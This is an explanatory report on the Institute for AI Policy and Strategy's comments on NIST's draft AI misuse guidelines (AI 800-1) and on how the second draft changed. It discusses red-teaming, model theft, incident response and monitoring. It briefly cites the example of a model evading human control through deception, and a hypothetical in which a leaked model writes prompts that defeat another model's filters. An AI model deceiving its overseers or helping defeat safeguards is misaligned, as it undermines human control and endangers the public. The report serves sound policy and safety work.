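# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 comments on NIST's draft guidelines for managing AI misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1)

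## What did NIST propose in July 2024, and who is IAPS?

NIST AI 800-1 contains draft US government guidelines on how developers of powerful general-purpose AI models can keep others from using them to do harm. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first draft in July 2024 and invited comments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US policy research nonprofit, was among the organisations that replied, sending six recommendations on topics ranging from the order of the guidelines to the theft of models.

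NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and voluntary guidance and is not a regulator. Its work on AI misuse began with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines to help AI developers carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to misuse a system or get past its safeguards. This work had to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of "dual-use foundation models".

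In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced AISI, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. AISI's tasks included developing standards for testing AI models and providing test environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks. AISI released its draft guidelines on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists them as one of five products released that day, three of which were final versions of documents that had already undergone public comment.

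### Which models, which harms

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It is "dual-use" because it performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

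The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. The last example fits the guidelines awkwardly. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covers only the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and a model that escapes human control on its own involves no such person. AISI kept the example by treating deception as something a model might help a malicious person to do. It also added two harms that people were already causing with AI: child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people.

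AISI left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (false output presented as fact), and referred readers to other guidance. It also left out accidents, but said so only in an endnote. In the same endnote, it excluded smaller, specialised models, including some image generators, while acknowledging that people can misuse those too.

The draft is mainly for a model's initial developer, because that company has the most control over what the model can do, how others access it and which safeguards it has. A cloud company that leads the deployment of someone else's model takes on part of the responsibility. Downstream developers, outside auditors and government agencies also have roles, but AISI did not write the practices for them.

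### Seven objectives

AISI built the draft on NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, in which NIST sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The draft has its own layers. An objective is an outcome to aim for, and a practice is a suggested way to reach it. Under each practice come recommendations, which are details that often decide whether the practice works, and then documentation, meaning information a developer could share to show whether and how it followed the practice. There are 21 practices in all, under seven objectives:

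1. Before building a model, work out who might misuse it and how, and estimate its capabilities from those of similar models.
2. Decide what level of misuse risk is unacceptable, and plan the security and safeguards needed to stay below it.
3. Prevent theft of the model, above all of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that let whoever copies them run it.
4. Measure the risk of misuse, by testing for dangerous capabilities and by having red teams attack the safeguards.
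5. Release the model, or widen access to it, only when the risk is within the limits the company has set.
6. After release, watch for misuse, respond to it, and protect the employees and outside researchers who report problems.
7. Publish regular reports on misuse risk and how the company manages it, and send verified cases of misuse to incident databases.

A company could meet an objective in another way, but AISI then wanted a similar level of documentation, with reasons to think the alternative works at least as well.

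### One practice, followed through

Practice 1.1 is to keep a list of threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, for what task, by what route and with what harm. In offensive hacking, for example, the capability of concern might be the automatic discovery of software flaws, the actor a criminal gang, and the task breaking into hospital networks to lock the records and demand a ransom. If a hostile government used the same capability for spying, that would be a separate profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute made this explicit only in its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

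AISI suggested that developers consult outside experts to find gaps in the list, and perhaps let them experiment freely with the model. Developers would document the list, how they chose the profiles and judged that they covered enough, and which experts took part. AISI cited frontier safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic as references for such a list. In these published policies, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

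Much of the rest of the draft depends on these profiles. Under Practice 1.2, the developer estimates how much the model would help the gang compared with the tools it already has. The second draft calls this difference marginal risk and includes an appendix with a sample calculation. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the average attacker's working time. Each attack then takes 0.8 times as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to attempts, the marginal risk is a quarter of the harm that this kind of attack already does. AISI did not expect the real relationship to be so simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, or easier attacks may attract new attackers, which would raise it.

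The developer then sets a risk threshold for the profile (Practice 2.1), tests whether the model has the capability (4.1), has a red team try to get past the safeguards (4.2), and decides whether to release (5.3), preferably with some margin for error. If nobody listed a threat, the developer sets no threshold for it, probably doesn't test for it, and may only learn of it from monitoring after release.

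### The trouble with measurement

Before setting out the objectives, AISI listed seven reasons why misuse risk is hard to measure. The most difficult is the uncertain link between test scores and real harm. A model may do well on questions about pathogens, but an attack also requires physical infrastructure and a means of distribution, and controls on dangerous materials may matter far more than the model's knowledge. Attackers may also already have tools that suit them better. A high score can therefore overstate the danger, and AISI warned that low-cost early benchmarks sometimes indicate a risk that more realistic tests do not confirm.

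Tests can understate the danger too. Malicious people may have rare expertise or spend more time than evaluators do. Evaluators also cannot realistically simulate some crimes, because making a volatile substance or generating intimate images of a real person would itself be dangerous or unethical. AISI added that knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded, that many AI companies lack staff who could judge such risks, and that methods for testing safeguards were at an early stage. Developers also cannot precisely predict a model's dangers from its size or training data.

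This is in some tension with the practices themselves. In Practice 4.1, for instance, AISI let developers begin with cheap tests on tasks easier than the dangerous one. If the model fails the easy task, it presumably cannot do the hard one, so the developer can save expensive tests for models that pass or give unclear results. But AISI had also conceded that performance on one task may be poor evidence about another, even when the two look related. It therefore told developers to allow for the chance that the dangerous capability is greater than the easier test showed.

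Under Practice 4.1, AISI also recommended testing a model as a determined attacker might equip it. A model's affordances are the tools, access and surrounding software available to it, and they affect what it can do. One important kind is scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through many steps. AISI asked developers to estimate what an attacker could do with the model's weights and such additions, and to account for any gap between the attacker's effort and the evaluators'. It did not explain how to estimate the size of that gap.

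The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) addressed this weakness in its comments, asking AISI to give technical guidance where any existed and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". That seems fair for the measurement practices. It is less persuasive for the ones on incident drills or staff who raise concerns, because a company can adopt those without measuring anything.

### Voluntary guidelines and a public consultation

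NIST described the draft as "voluntary best practices", and AISI presented the practices as suggestions that might not suit every case. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring them, but the practices were linked to one legal duty. Section 4.2 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report how those models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Secretary set other criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

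The formal consultation opened on 8 August 2024 with NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Comments were due by 9 September, 45 days after the draft's release. AISI welcomed input on any part of the text and added five optional questions:

- What practical obstacles would developers meet?
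- How do misuse risks differ with the way a company releases a model, and between text, images and audio?
- How could the guidance better reflect the role of real-world monitoring?
- How could documentation be useful without exposing confidential information?
- How could developers and their partners work together better?

AISI would not accept confidential submissions, so a company that wanted to use proprietary details to illustrate a problem had to make them public or leave them out.

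Quite different organizations commented on the draft. Schuett, Williams and colleagues submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. The Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington (EPIC, 2024) filed on the last day for comments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, commended the draft in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but wanted it to address misuse that cascades through networks of AI agents.

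### IAPS and its earlier advice

IAPS is a think tank that works on reducing the risks of advanced AI. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, it describes itself as nonpartisan and says it takes no money from for-profit organisations, which matters because it advises on how the government should treat AI companies. At the time, it had three teams, working on AI regulation, the governance of computing power, and China and international governance.

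IAPS had already advised NIST once under the same executive order. On 2 February 2024, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) answered a broader request for information with seven recommendations, in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*. They wanted outside evaluators to have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do their work well. They asked NIST to recommend incident response plans with set thresholds for action, and to give guidance on threat modelling, which means identifying likely attackers and their methods. They also wanted developers to address safety earlier in a model's development and to use several defences that do not all fail for the same reason. Finally, they asked NIST to distinguish the different kinds of testing called red-teaming and to encourage realistic simulation of well-funded, persistent attackers.

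Many of these requests have counterparts in the July draft. The first practice covers threat profiles, Practice 4.2 favours independent red teams with resources comparable to a real attacker's, and Practice 6.2 covers incident response. Other requests have no counterpart. IAPS had wanted incident plans to cover risks from model autonomy, which mostly fall outside guidelines about deliberate misuse, and the draft's glossary repeats the order's single definition of red-teaming. The overlap is weak evidence that IAPS influenced the draft, since threat modelling and incident response are standard ideas in cybersecurity and AISI could have taken them from many places.

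An endnote to Practice 6.2 is firmer evidence. AISI advised developers there to plan ahead for new kinds of misuse, for instance by preparing to restrict access to a model, and cited *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an IAPS paper on how companies can limit or withdraw a model after release. All three authors had also signed the February response. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* called for more detailed guidance on misuse after deployment, and so asked AISI to expand a passage that already cited IAPS research.

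## What did IAPS ask NIST to change?

IAPS made six recommendations, and its public summary covers each in a few lines. The summary is unsigned and undated, but IAPS presumably filed its comments by 9 September 2024, because NIST had warned that it might not consider later ones. The summary includes little beyond the topic for the last three requests. For example, IAPS wanted "several changes" to the section on model theft, but the summary doesn't list them. Earlier IAPS papers are the best guide to its reasons, though IAPS may have argued differently in the submission.

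### Following a model's life

IAPS first asked NIST to rearrange the seven objectives to follow a model's life, "from pre-training assessment to post-incident analysis". The draft was already close to that order, and AISI had also told developers to work out which practices mattered most at each stage. Much of this request therefore looks like tidying.

The order of the guidelines matters more for work that developers have to do early. For example, they can make a model less dangerous by removing harmful material, such as certain biological data, before training. AISI listed this in an appendix of example safeguards, and pointed developers to the appendix in Practice 5.2, on preparing for release. By then the model has already learned from the data. AISI does tell developers in Practice 2.2 to plan their safeguards in advance, so a careful reader would probably still consider filtering in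 time. But arranging the guidelines by phase would put data filtering under data collection.

IAPS researchers had already sketched such an arrangement in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which divided a model's life into six phases. The last column of the table below shows the nearest equivalent to each phase in AISI's first draft.

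| Phase | Examples of safety work | Nearest place in the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plan scope and design architecture | Record expected capabilities; set requirements for later go/no-go decisions | Objectives 1 and 2 |
| Collect and process data | Filter out dangerous material; check for tampering | Appendix B (filtering only) |
| Train and align model | Use a secure computing cluster; limit access to the weights | Objective 3 |
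| Evaluate, iterate and mitigate | Test inside and outside the company; fix what the tests find | Objectives 4 and 5 |
| Staged deployment | Release to trusted users first; be willing not to release | Objective 5 and Appendix B |
| Operate and monitor | Watch for misuse; restrict access if necessary | Objective 6 |

IAPS mainly argued that problems are cheaper to fix early, when fewer other parts depend on the faulty one. It compared fixing them late to finding defective steel in the concrete of a finished skyscraper. Some attacks also happen early, such as tampering with training data to change how the finished model behaves, and tests just before release may not reveal them.

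The same paper contains the best argument against the request. Ee and colleagues conceded that security and transparency span all the phases, so a developer that works through them in order may miss gaps in either. They also advised developers and policymakers to start with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts work by function, because it was more detailed than any existing account of the phases. AISI had done that. IAPS was now asking it to take the next step and organize the guidelines by phase, and AISI would have had to either repeat its advice on theft in several phases or leave it outside the sequence.

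Changing the order would put very little burden on developers. Adding post-incident analysis at the end of the sequence might be more of a burden, because the draft largely lacked it. AISI wanted companies to learn from misuse in general, but it told them to plan how incidents would shape later decisions only for cases where they could no longer restrict access to a model.

### What a model can do with tools

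AISI's draft covered model capabilities in two practices. Under Practice 1.3, the developer estimates a model's capabilities from similar models before building it, and judges how uncertain the estimate is. If the estimate is uncertain and does not rule out a serious risk, AISI suggested also taking measurements during development. Under Practice 4.1, the developer tests its own model.

IAPS wanted both practices to account for affordances, meaning the scaffolding, tools and other components that help determine what a model can do. It recommended assessing a model's capabilities with these components as well as its "absolute" capabilities.

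AISI had already included most of what IAPS wanted in Practice 4.1, where the sixth recommendation calls for tests with tools. IAPS's version would have added a separate score for the model without tools. In Practice 5.3, AISI also advised companies to leave a margin of safety at release because attackers may later find ways to augment a model. But IAPS had found a real gap in Practice 1.3, where AISI did not mention tools.

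An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will have a 20% chance of completing each task in a hacking test. That is below the 50% it considers dangerous, so it goes ahead. An attacker then adds a program that checks each attempt and has the model retry failed tasks, up to five attempts per task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The model now completes about 67% of the tasks, well over the developer's limit, even though the forecast for the model alone was correct.

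Retries would probably help less than this because real attempts are not independent. A model that misunderstands a task will tend to fail it every time. But other tools might help more, for instance by letting the model run code or look up facts it never learned. Tools also affect the comparison with older models. If testers gave an older model good tools and the developer plans to test the new one without any, the two scores will be a poor guide to which model is more capable.

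Affordances can also change after release. O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers can send each hour. Software that runs the model as an agent used to stall after a few minutes of every hour. With the higher limit it works properly, and start-ups sell it to the public. Journalists later discover that opposition forces have used such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. Because the model's weights never changed, a forecast that covered only the model could not have caught this, though one that included agent software might have.

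The two scores IAPS wanted would also help a developer choose safeguards. If a model is dangerous only when it can browse the web or run for hours without supervision, the developer can withhold those features and keep the rest of the service. This works only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, attackers can add whatever tools they like, so the score with tools is the relevant measure of risk.

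The main drawback is the number of tests. Four sets of tools and ten threat profiles make 40 combinations, and someone has to get the tools working well for each one, because a pooor setup would understate the danger. Forecasts are harder still, because the developer has to guess which tools will exist by the time attackers get the model. IAPS's summary has no suggestion for how to do that. A developer could at least record which tools produced each score it used, which would take little effort.

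### Responding to misuse

Objective 6 in the first draft covered both collecting information about misuse and responding to it. Four of its five practices covered monitoring and reporting problems, and only Practice 6.2 covered the response. In that practice, AISI told companies to assign responsibilities, plan for plausible new kinds of misuse, consider holding drills, and decide what to do when they could not reduce access to a model.

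IAPS asked AISI to split the objective in two and proposed the title "Respond to post-deployment misuse risks and incidents" for the new objective. The value of this request depends on what AISI would have put there, which IAPS outlined in its submission but not in the summary.

*Deployment corrections*, the 2023 IAPS paper that AISI had cited at Practice 6.2, gives a good idea of what a fuller objective might contain. O'Brien and colleagues adapted their process from NIST's own guide to handling computer security incidents, and divided it into four stages:

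1. **Preparation.** The company identifies threats, decides what evidence will trigger a response, and settles who has the authority to act. It also agrees with important customers what they will use if the model becomes unavailable.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data on how people use the model, separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass serious cases to senior managers.
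3. **Execution.** The company alerts the government or other developers where necessary, limits the damage, and then tries to fix the cause.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The company tests the repaired model before restoring service, tells customers what happened, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

The corrections range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. In between, a company can limit how often people use the model, remove features, or forbid certain applications. In the hypothetical case of the agents, the company brings back its hourly limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical fields, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

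The paper is most useful on triggers, which AISI did not discuss in Practice 6.2. In one example, the threat is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or even a harmless organism that requires similar skills. Managers then hold an emergency meeting and move most users to an older model until they have solved the problem. Without a trigger set in advance, they would have to decide during the crisis how much evidence was enough, when shutting down the service would lose them money.

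The authority to shut down a model matters for the same reason. In another scenario, the head of the security team shuts one down early in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's plan allows it.

All this is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues suggested basing the work in a security operations centre, which typically has staff on duty day and night. They also listed reasons a company might hesitate to use its own plan: customers' products may break, some customers may leave for competitors, and the company may face legal claims if its contracts do not allow it to withdraw the service. Voluntary guidelines cannot remove the risk that a cautious company will lose business to a less cautious one, although a common standard might make it less embarrassing to withdraw a model.

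The paper also has a large gap. It excludes open-source models from its process because a developer cannot restrict a model that other people run on their own computers. AISI at least acknowledged that situation in its single practice, though it could offer only lessons for the next model.

The draft contained the core of an incident response process, but IAPS was right that much of the detail was missing. NIST also seems to consider the matter unsettled, since its staff asked in undated slides on AI incidents, including deliberate misuse, whether the existing guidance on incident response was sufficient.

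### Model theft

In its fourth request, IAPS recommended changes to "Objective 3: Assess the risk of model theft from relevant threat actors". That is the title of Practice 3.1, one of three practices under Objective 3, which is called "Manage the risks of model theft". IAPS probably meant the whole objective, since it asked for more guidance on "addressing" the risk, but it may have meant only that practice.

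The draft was already strict on model theft. Under Practice 3.1, a developer should consider who might steal the model, including its own employees, and may hire testers to attack its security. Under Practice 3.2, it should combine a planned model's estimated capabilities with the probability of theft, and adjust or halt development if the result exceeds its limit. Practice 3.3 covers defences, including limits on staff access to the weights and protection against extraction attacks, where an outsider reconstructs parts of a model by sending it many queries.

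The draft did not explain how to turn these instructions into decisions. AISI wanted security to be "proportionate" to the risk but did not say which defences would stop a criminal gang and which would stop a foreign intelligence service. It also did not explain how to estimate the probability of theft. If a company puts that probability at 5% when it is really 20%, and multiplies it by the expected harm, it will underestimate the risk by a factor of four. More guidance on either point would have been valuable.

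Earlier IAPS work does not show what the organisation would have proposed. O'Brien and colleagues left theft prevention to security experts, but explained that it mattered to the rest of their plan because a company cannot restrict a stolen copy of its model. They also described a hypothetical case in which one developer's model weights leak and attackers use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a competitor's more capable model. The competitor then has to withdraw its model from the market. A developer that considered only what thieves could do with its own model might miss this threat, which AISI did not mention.

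Better security would probably cost developers more than any of IAPS's other requests. It requires specialised staff and equipment, and limits on access to the weights can slow their own researchers. If a company plans to publish its weights, most of this spending would be pointless after release. AISI allowed for this by asking for protection against theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk".

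### Red teams before release

In Practice 4.2, AISI said that any claim that attackers are unlikely to be able to misuse a model should rest on a red team with adequate resources having tried to do so under realistic conditions and failed. If the team had less skill, time or money than a real attacker, AISI suggested making its task easier to compensate. Elsewhere in the draft, red teams test a company's computer security, check new safeguards, and try to evade the company's monitoring.

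IAPS asked AISI to recommend "additional ways" of using red teams before release. Its response to NIST in February 2024 offers some candidates. Ee and colleagues described four kinds of exercise there:

- **In-house testing.** Microsoft had about 20 of its own specialists explore GPT-4 and Bing freely, and later had more than 50 take part in weekly sessions.
- **Testing by outside experts.** OpenAI hired 50 people to examine GPT-4 before release. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on it.
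- **Mass participation.** About 2,200 people attacked several companies' models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. They had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 tasks.
- **Adversary simulation.** The research organisation RAND asked 14 teams of three to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and others had only the internet. Eight specialists then judged the plans.

Practice 4.2 is closest to adversary simulation, because the team pursues a fixed goal with resources like those of a real attacker. Practice 1.1 leaves room for outside experts to explore more freely, and Practice 6.5 leaves room for rewards to the public, but only after release. The draft does not include an open contest before release.

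RAND's use of a comparison group would have been a more important one. If a team with a language model produces a workable plan, the developer still doesn't know whether the team needed the model. Comparing its plan with those of teams that have only internet access helps answer that question. AISI had asked for such a comparison in Practice 1.2 but did not suggest using red teams to make it.

The cost varies widely. OpenAI paid its experts about $100 an hour, which implies total fees of $50,000 to $200,000. That is a lot for a small company, though not for a leading AI company. RAND's exercise needed 42 participants as well as the judges, and covered only one kind of attack. Ee and colleagues therefore suggested reserving adversary simulation for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic. IAPS had been less demanding here than AISI, which did not limit Practice 4.2 to the worst threats.

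### Monitoring and disclosure

Finally, IAPS asked for more guidance on how companies collect information about misuse after release (Objective 6) and what they disclose about the risk (Objective 7). Its proposal to move incident response to a separate objective would have left Objective 6 to cover only information gathering.

AISI had already written a good deal about both subjects. It said developers should monitor the channels through which people use a model, using automatic filters first and human reviewers where needed. They should ask other companies that distribute the model to do the same and share what they find. AISI said developers' public reports should cover test results, safeguards, relevant training data and the company's internal decision-making. It also wanted developers to give information about their practices to independent recipients who could hold them to account, for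 example by publicising failures.

In earlier IAPS work, O'Brien and colleagues recommended testing released models regularly for dangerous capabilities, partly because new software can make an old model more capable. None of the five practices under Objective 6 includes this. AISI suggested letting selected outside researchers attack a model after release, but it did not ask the developer to repeat its own capability tests. A company that has kept those tests could run them again fairly cheaply.

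Disclosure to the government is another possible addition. In February, Ee and colleagues had wanted developers to share their incident response plans with relevant US agencies so that both sides could coordinate in an emergency. AISI recommended disclosure to the public, independent recipients and incident databases, but did not single out government agencies.

More monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, and staff learn to ignore alarms when too many are false. O'Brien and colleagues warned about excessive data and the exhaustion it causes among security workers. Detailed public reports could also help attackers, so AISI told companies to describe their safeguards only in as much detail as they could without making them ineffective.

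AISI also probably could not have told developers much more about monitoring in 2024. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still described the best practices, methods and terminology for monitoring AI systems after deployment as "nascent".

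## Which of IAPS's requests appear in the second draft?

AISI's second draft, released on 15 January 2025, includes parts of five of the six requests, but not the separate objective on responding to misuse. The last column of the table below shows whether the text changed in the way IAPS wanted, not whether IAPS caused the change.

| IAPS's request | Second draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the objectives by a model's lifecycle | Same seven objectives in the same order, with a new diagram linking them to lifecycle stages | Partly met |
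| Take account of tools and other affordances when forecasting and testing capabilities | Tests inside a larger system, with scaffolding and fine-tuning; nothing on tools in the forecasting practice | Partly met |
| Create a separate objective for responding to misuse | Response is still a single practice under Objective 6 | Not met |
| Give more guidance on model theft | Theft becomes "unauthorized access"; a few more defences and standards, but one practice fewer | Partly met |
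| Recommend more uses of red teams before release | Tests with and without safeguards; independence becomes one factor to consider | Partly met |
| Give more guidance on monitoring and disclosure | Reports also cover tests after release; no call for independent recipients who can hold developers to account | Partly met |

### Lifecycle

The new diagram shows the objectives in two inner circles and the stages of a model's life around the outside. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that three of the objectives (planning, protecting the model and disclosure) may apply at every stage. Ee and colleagues had raised the same difficulty in 2023, and a diagram shows this overlap better than a numbered list would.

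Some smaller changes probably help developers more. In Objective 1, AISI moved capability forecasting from third to first. A developer now estimates what its model will be able to do, then lists who might misuse those capabilities and assesses the risk. Practice 2.1, which covers planning, now refers to the appendix of safeguards, so developers see it while they can still filter the training data.

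In the second draft, AISI widened its advice on learning from incidents. It now advises developers to plan how any misuse will affect later decisions, especially when they may be unable to restrict access to the model. This is a small step towards the post-incident analysis that IAPS wanted.

### Affordances

AISI came closest to IAPS's position on testing. In Practice 4.1, it now tells developers to measure capabilities during training, after training, and when the model is part of a downstream system. It also tells them to seek the best performance they can get by adjusting prompts, adding scaffolding or fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). A developer that did all this would have roughly the two scores IAPS wanted, one with tools and one without.

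AISI also added an appendix on measurement that describes six test settings. In the simplest, the model answers written questions. In the second, it can also use tools, such as Python for a mathematics problem or bioinformatics software for a biology problem. AISI noted that this may better indicate performance under realistic conditions. In the other settings, the model works on a computer, talks with people, or takes part in a real or simulated physical task, such as a laboratory procedure.

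AISI still does not mention tools in its practice on forecasting (1.3 in the first draft, now 1.1). It added that developers should find out how often people misuse similar models and how useful those models are for harmful tasks. People often use such models with tools, so this evidence would reflect existing tools, but it would reveal little about tools built after the new model comes out. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, AISI goes a bit further and lists an attacker's ability to develop tools and fine-tune a model among the things to assess.

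The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a nonprofit that AI companies support, had also asked AISI to distinguish models from systems. The Forum pointed out that finished products often have safeguards that the underlying model lacks, so testing the model alone may make the product look more dangerous than it is. IAPS, by contrast, was worried about tools that make a product more dangerous than the model. Testing the model and the finished product would satisfy both organisations.

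### Response to misuse

AISI renamed Objective 6 "Monitor and respond to misuse" but did not divide it, and Practice 6.2 is still the only practice about responding to misuse. AISI broadened the practice's advice on learning from incidents, but otherwise mostly left its four short recommendations unchanged or weakened them. It now recommends drills only "if appropriate given the level of risk of the deployment". The second draft also drops restricting access to the model as an example of a response, and mentions only stronger or additional safeguards.

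The appendix of safeguards in the second draft still includes restricting access. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) suggested that a company might roll back or withdraw a model that displayed "significant misuse risk". In the second, the risk has to be "sufficiently extreme". AISI still does not discuss what evidence should trigger a response or when a company should restore the service, the parts of the process that IAPS's earlier research covered best.

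The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar request. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI asked for protocols to quickly withdraw models that turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. At least two commenters therefore wanted a stronger response process, but the second draft didn't include one.

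### Model theft

The second draft defines "unauthorized access" almost the same way the first defined "model theft." AISI clarified, though, that the term generally refers to break-ins, not to customers who misuse legitimate access. It also added "if necessary" to the title of Objective 3, but the first draft already had that condition in the text below the title.

AISI added a few specific measures to the second draft. It suggests that developers require two people to act together to access the model weights, and that they use two NIST publications, on security controls and secure software, to help judge the probability of a break-in. It also recommends that cloud companies work with developers to make protection proportionate to the risk.

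But AISI also removed Practice 3.2, on estimating the risk from theft before building a model, and replaced it with a single recommendation. Under it, developers should build a model that depends on secrecy only if they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and should adjust or halt development if they learn the risk has risen. The standard is still demanding, but it no longer includes a calculation that an outsider could check. AISI still does not say which defences would stop which attackers.

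"Partly met" is therefore a generous description, and the additions are ones that many security specialists would have suggested.

### Red teams

In Practice 4.2, AISI added that developers should consider testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a downstream system. Developers can compare the results to see what prevents misuse. If a red team succeeds only against the model without safeguards, the safeguards are working. If it fails even without safeguards in place, the model may not be capable of the task.

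The new appendix on measurement also describes "uplift studies", in which people do a task with an AI system's help and evaluators measure how well they perform. In one example, novices use a model to write instructions for a complex task, and an expert grades the instructions. AISI also suggested comparing a model's performance with a human baseline. This approach is close to the RAND exercise that IAPS had described in February 2024, although AISI presented it as a way to measure capabilities, separate from red-teaming.

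Other changes made the red-teaming guidance less strict. In the first draft, AISI told developers to "rely on" red teams of outside experts who were meaningfully independent of the company. In the second draft, independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives. A company could follow this guidance by using a skilled team of its own employees.

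AISI also no longer says that a red team must fail to misuse the model before misuse can be called unlikely. It only asks developers to evaluate whether the team can misuse the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, responded to the second draft by asking for more emphasis on independent experts from diverse disciplines, who would help manage misuse risk generally (CDT, 2025).

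### Monitoring and disclosure

AISI now wants public reports to cover tests run after a model's release as well as before. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended post-release tests in 2023. But AISI added them only to the practice on publishing reports. None of the practices under Objective 6 includes running these tests, so a company that never retested its model would have no post-release results to report.

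The second draft's advice on monitoring is a little fuller. It says developers should work with cloud companies, outside researchers and law enforcement to track real incidents, and accept reports of misuse from the public as well as from employees. AISI now also suggests that a company might share sensitive documents only with national security authorities.

The most important change is in Practice 7.2, where AISI no longer asks developers to give details of their risk management to independent recipients. It now asks them to share these details "as appropriate" with other developers, companies that use the model and others in the supply chain, with the stated aim of advancing the science of AI safety. This might spread good methods, but a customer or competitor has less reason than an independent watchdog to expose a company's failures, and may depend on that company commercially.

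### What AISI changed without being asked by IAPS

Some of the biggest revisions don't match any request in IAPS's summary. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main ones, including more emphasis on marginal risk, advice suited to open models, guidance for the rest of the supply chain, and long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

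AISI now says that the whole document applies to the additional risk a model introduces. This keeps companies from working on dangers that already exist because of search engines. But the tools available to attackers also include other AI models. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next company to release a similar one adds much less risk and has correspondingly less to do under the guidelines.

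The new supply-chain section gives brief advice to eight groups, including cloud companies, app stores, academics and the public. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is much more detailed. For example, AISI describes three types of non-government attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess how much a model would help each one. AISI also suggests considering accidental harm by careless researchers, even though accidents are outside the scope of the main guidelines.

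The second draft removes risk thresholds, a change that NIST's list of updates does not mention. In Practice 2.1, AISI now tells developers to match each dangerous capability with suitable safeguards instead of setting a threshold for each threat profile. Developers should consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" and, under Practice 5.3, document why a release was within those tolerances, but no practice includes defining them.

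This also affects the margin of safety. Suppose a company rates a model's risk at 3 on some scale and will not accept more than 5. Under the first draft, its margin was the 2 points between the estimate and the limit. AISI now describes the margin as a gap between the estimated risk and the actual risk. The company might decide that the actual risk could be 4, but the practices give it no limit to compare with that number.

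AISI also softened the final decisions. The first draft said a company might modify, delay or cancel a release, and the second omits cancelling. The appendix of safeguards no longer includes the option of not developing a model, and suggests delay instead.

### Three other views on thresholds

Commenters on the first draft disagreed considerably about this. Schuett and colleagues argued that companies should not decide whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a risk threshold, because such estimates are too unreliable. They preferred capability thresholds, which companies can test more directly. For instance, a company might decide in advance not to release a model without specified safeguards if novices using it can complete a certain laboratory task. Risk thresholds would still help the company decide where to set the capability threshold.

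AISI's new Practice 2.1 resembles part of this proposal because it links capabilities to safeguards. But Schuett and colleagues wanted companies to set the thresholds in advance, and AISI did not ask for that. They also proposed that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release in a particular setting. AISI did not add a practice on safety cases.

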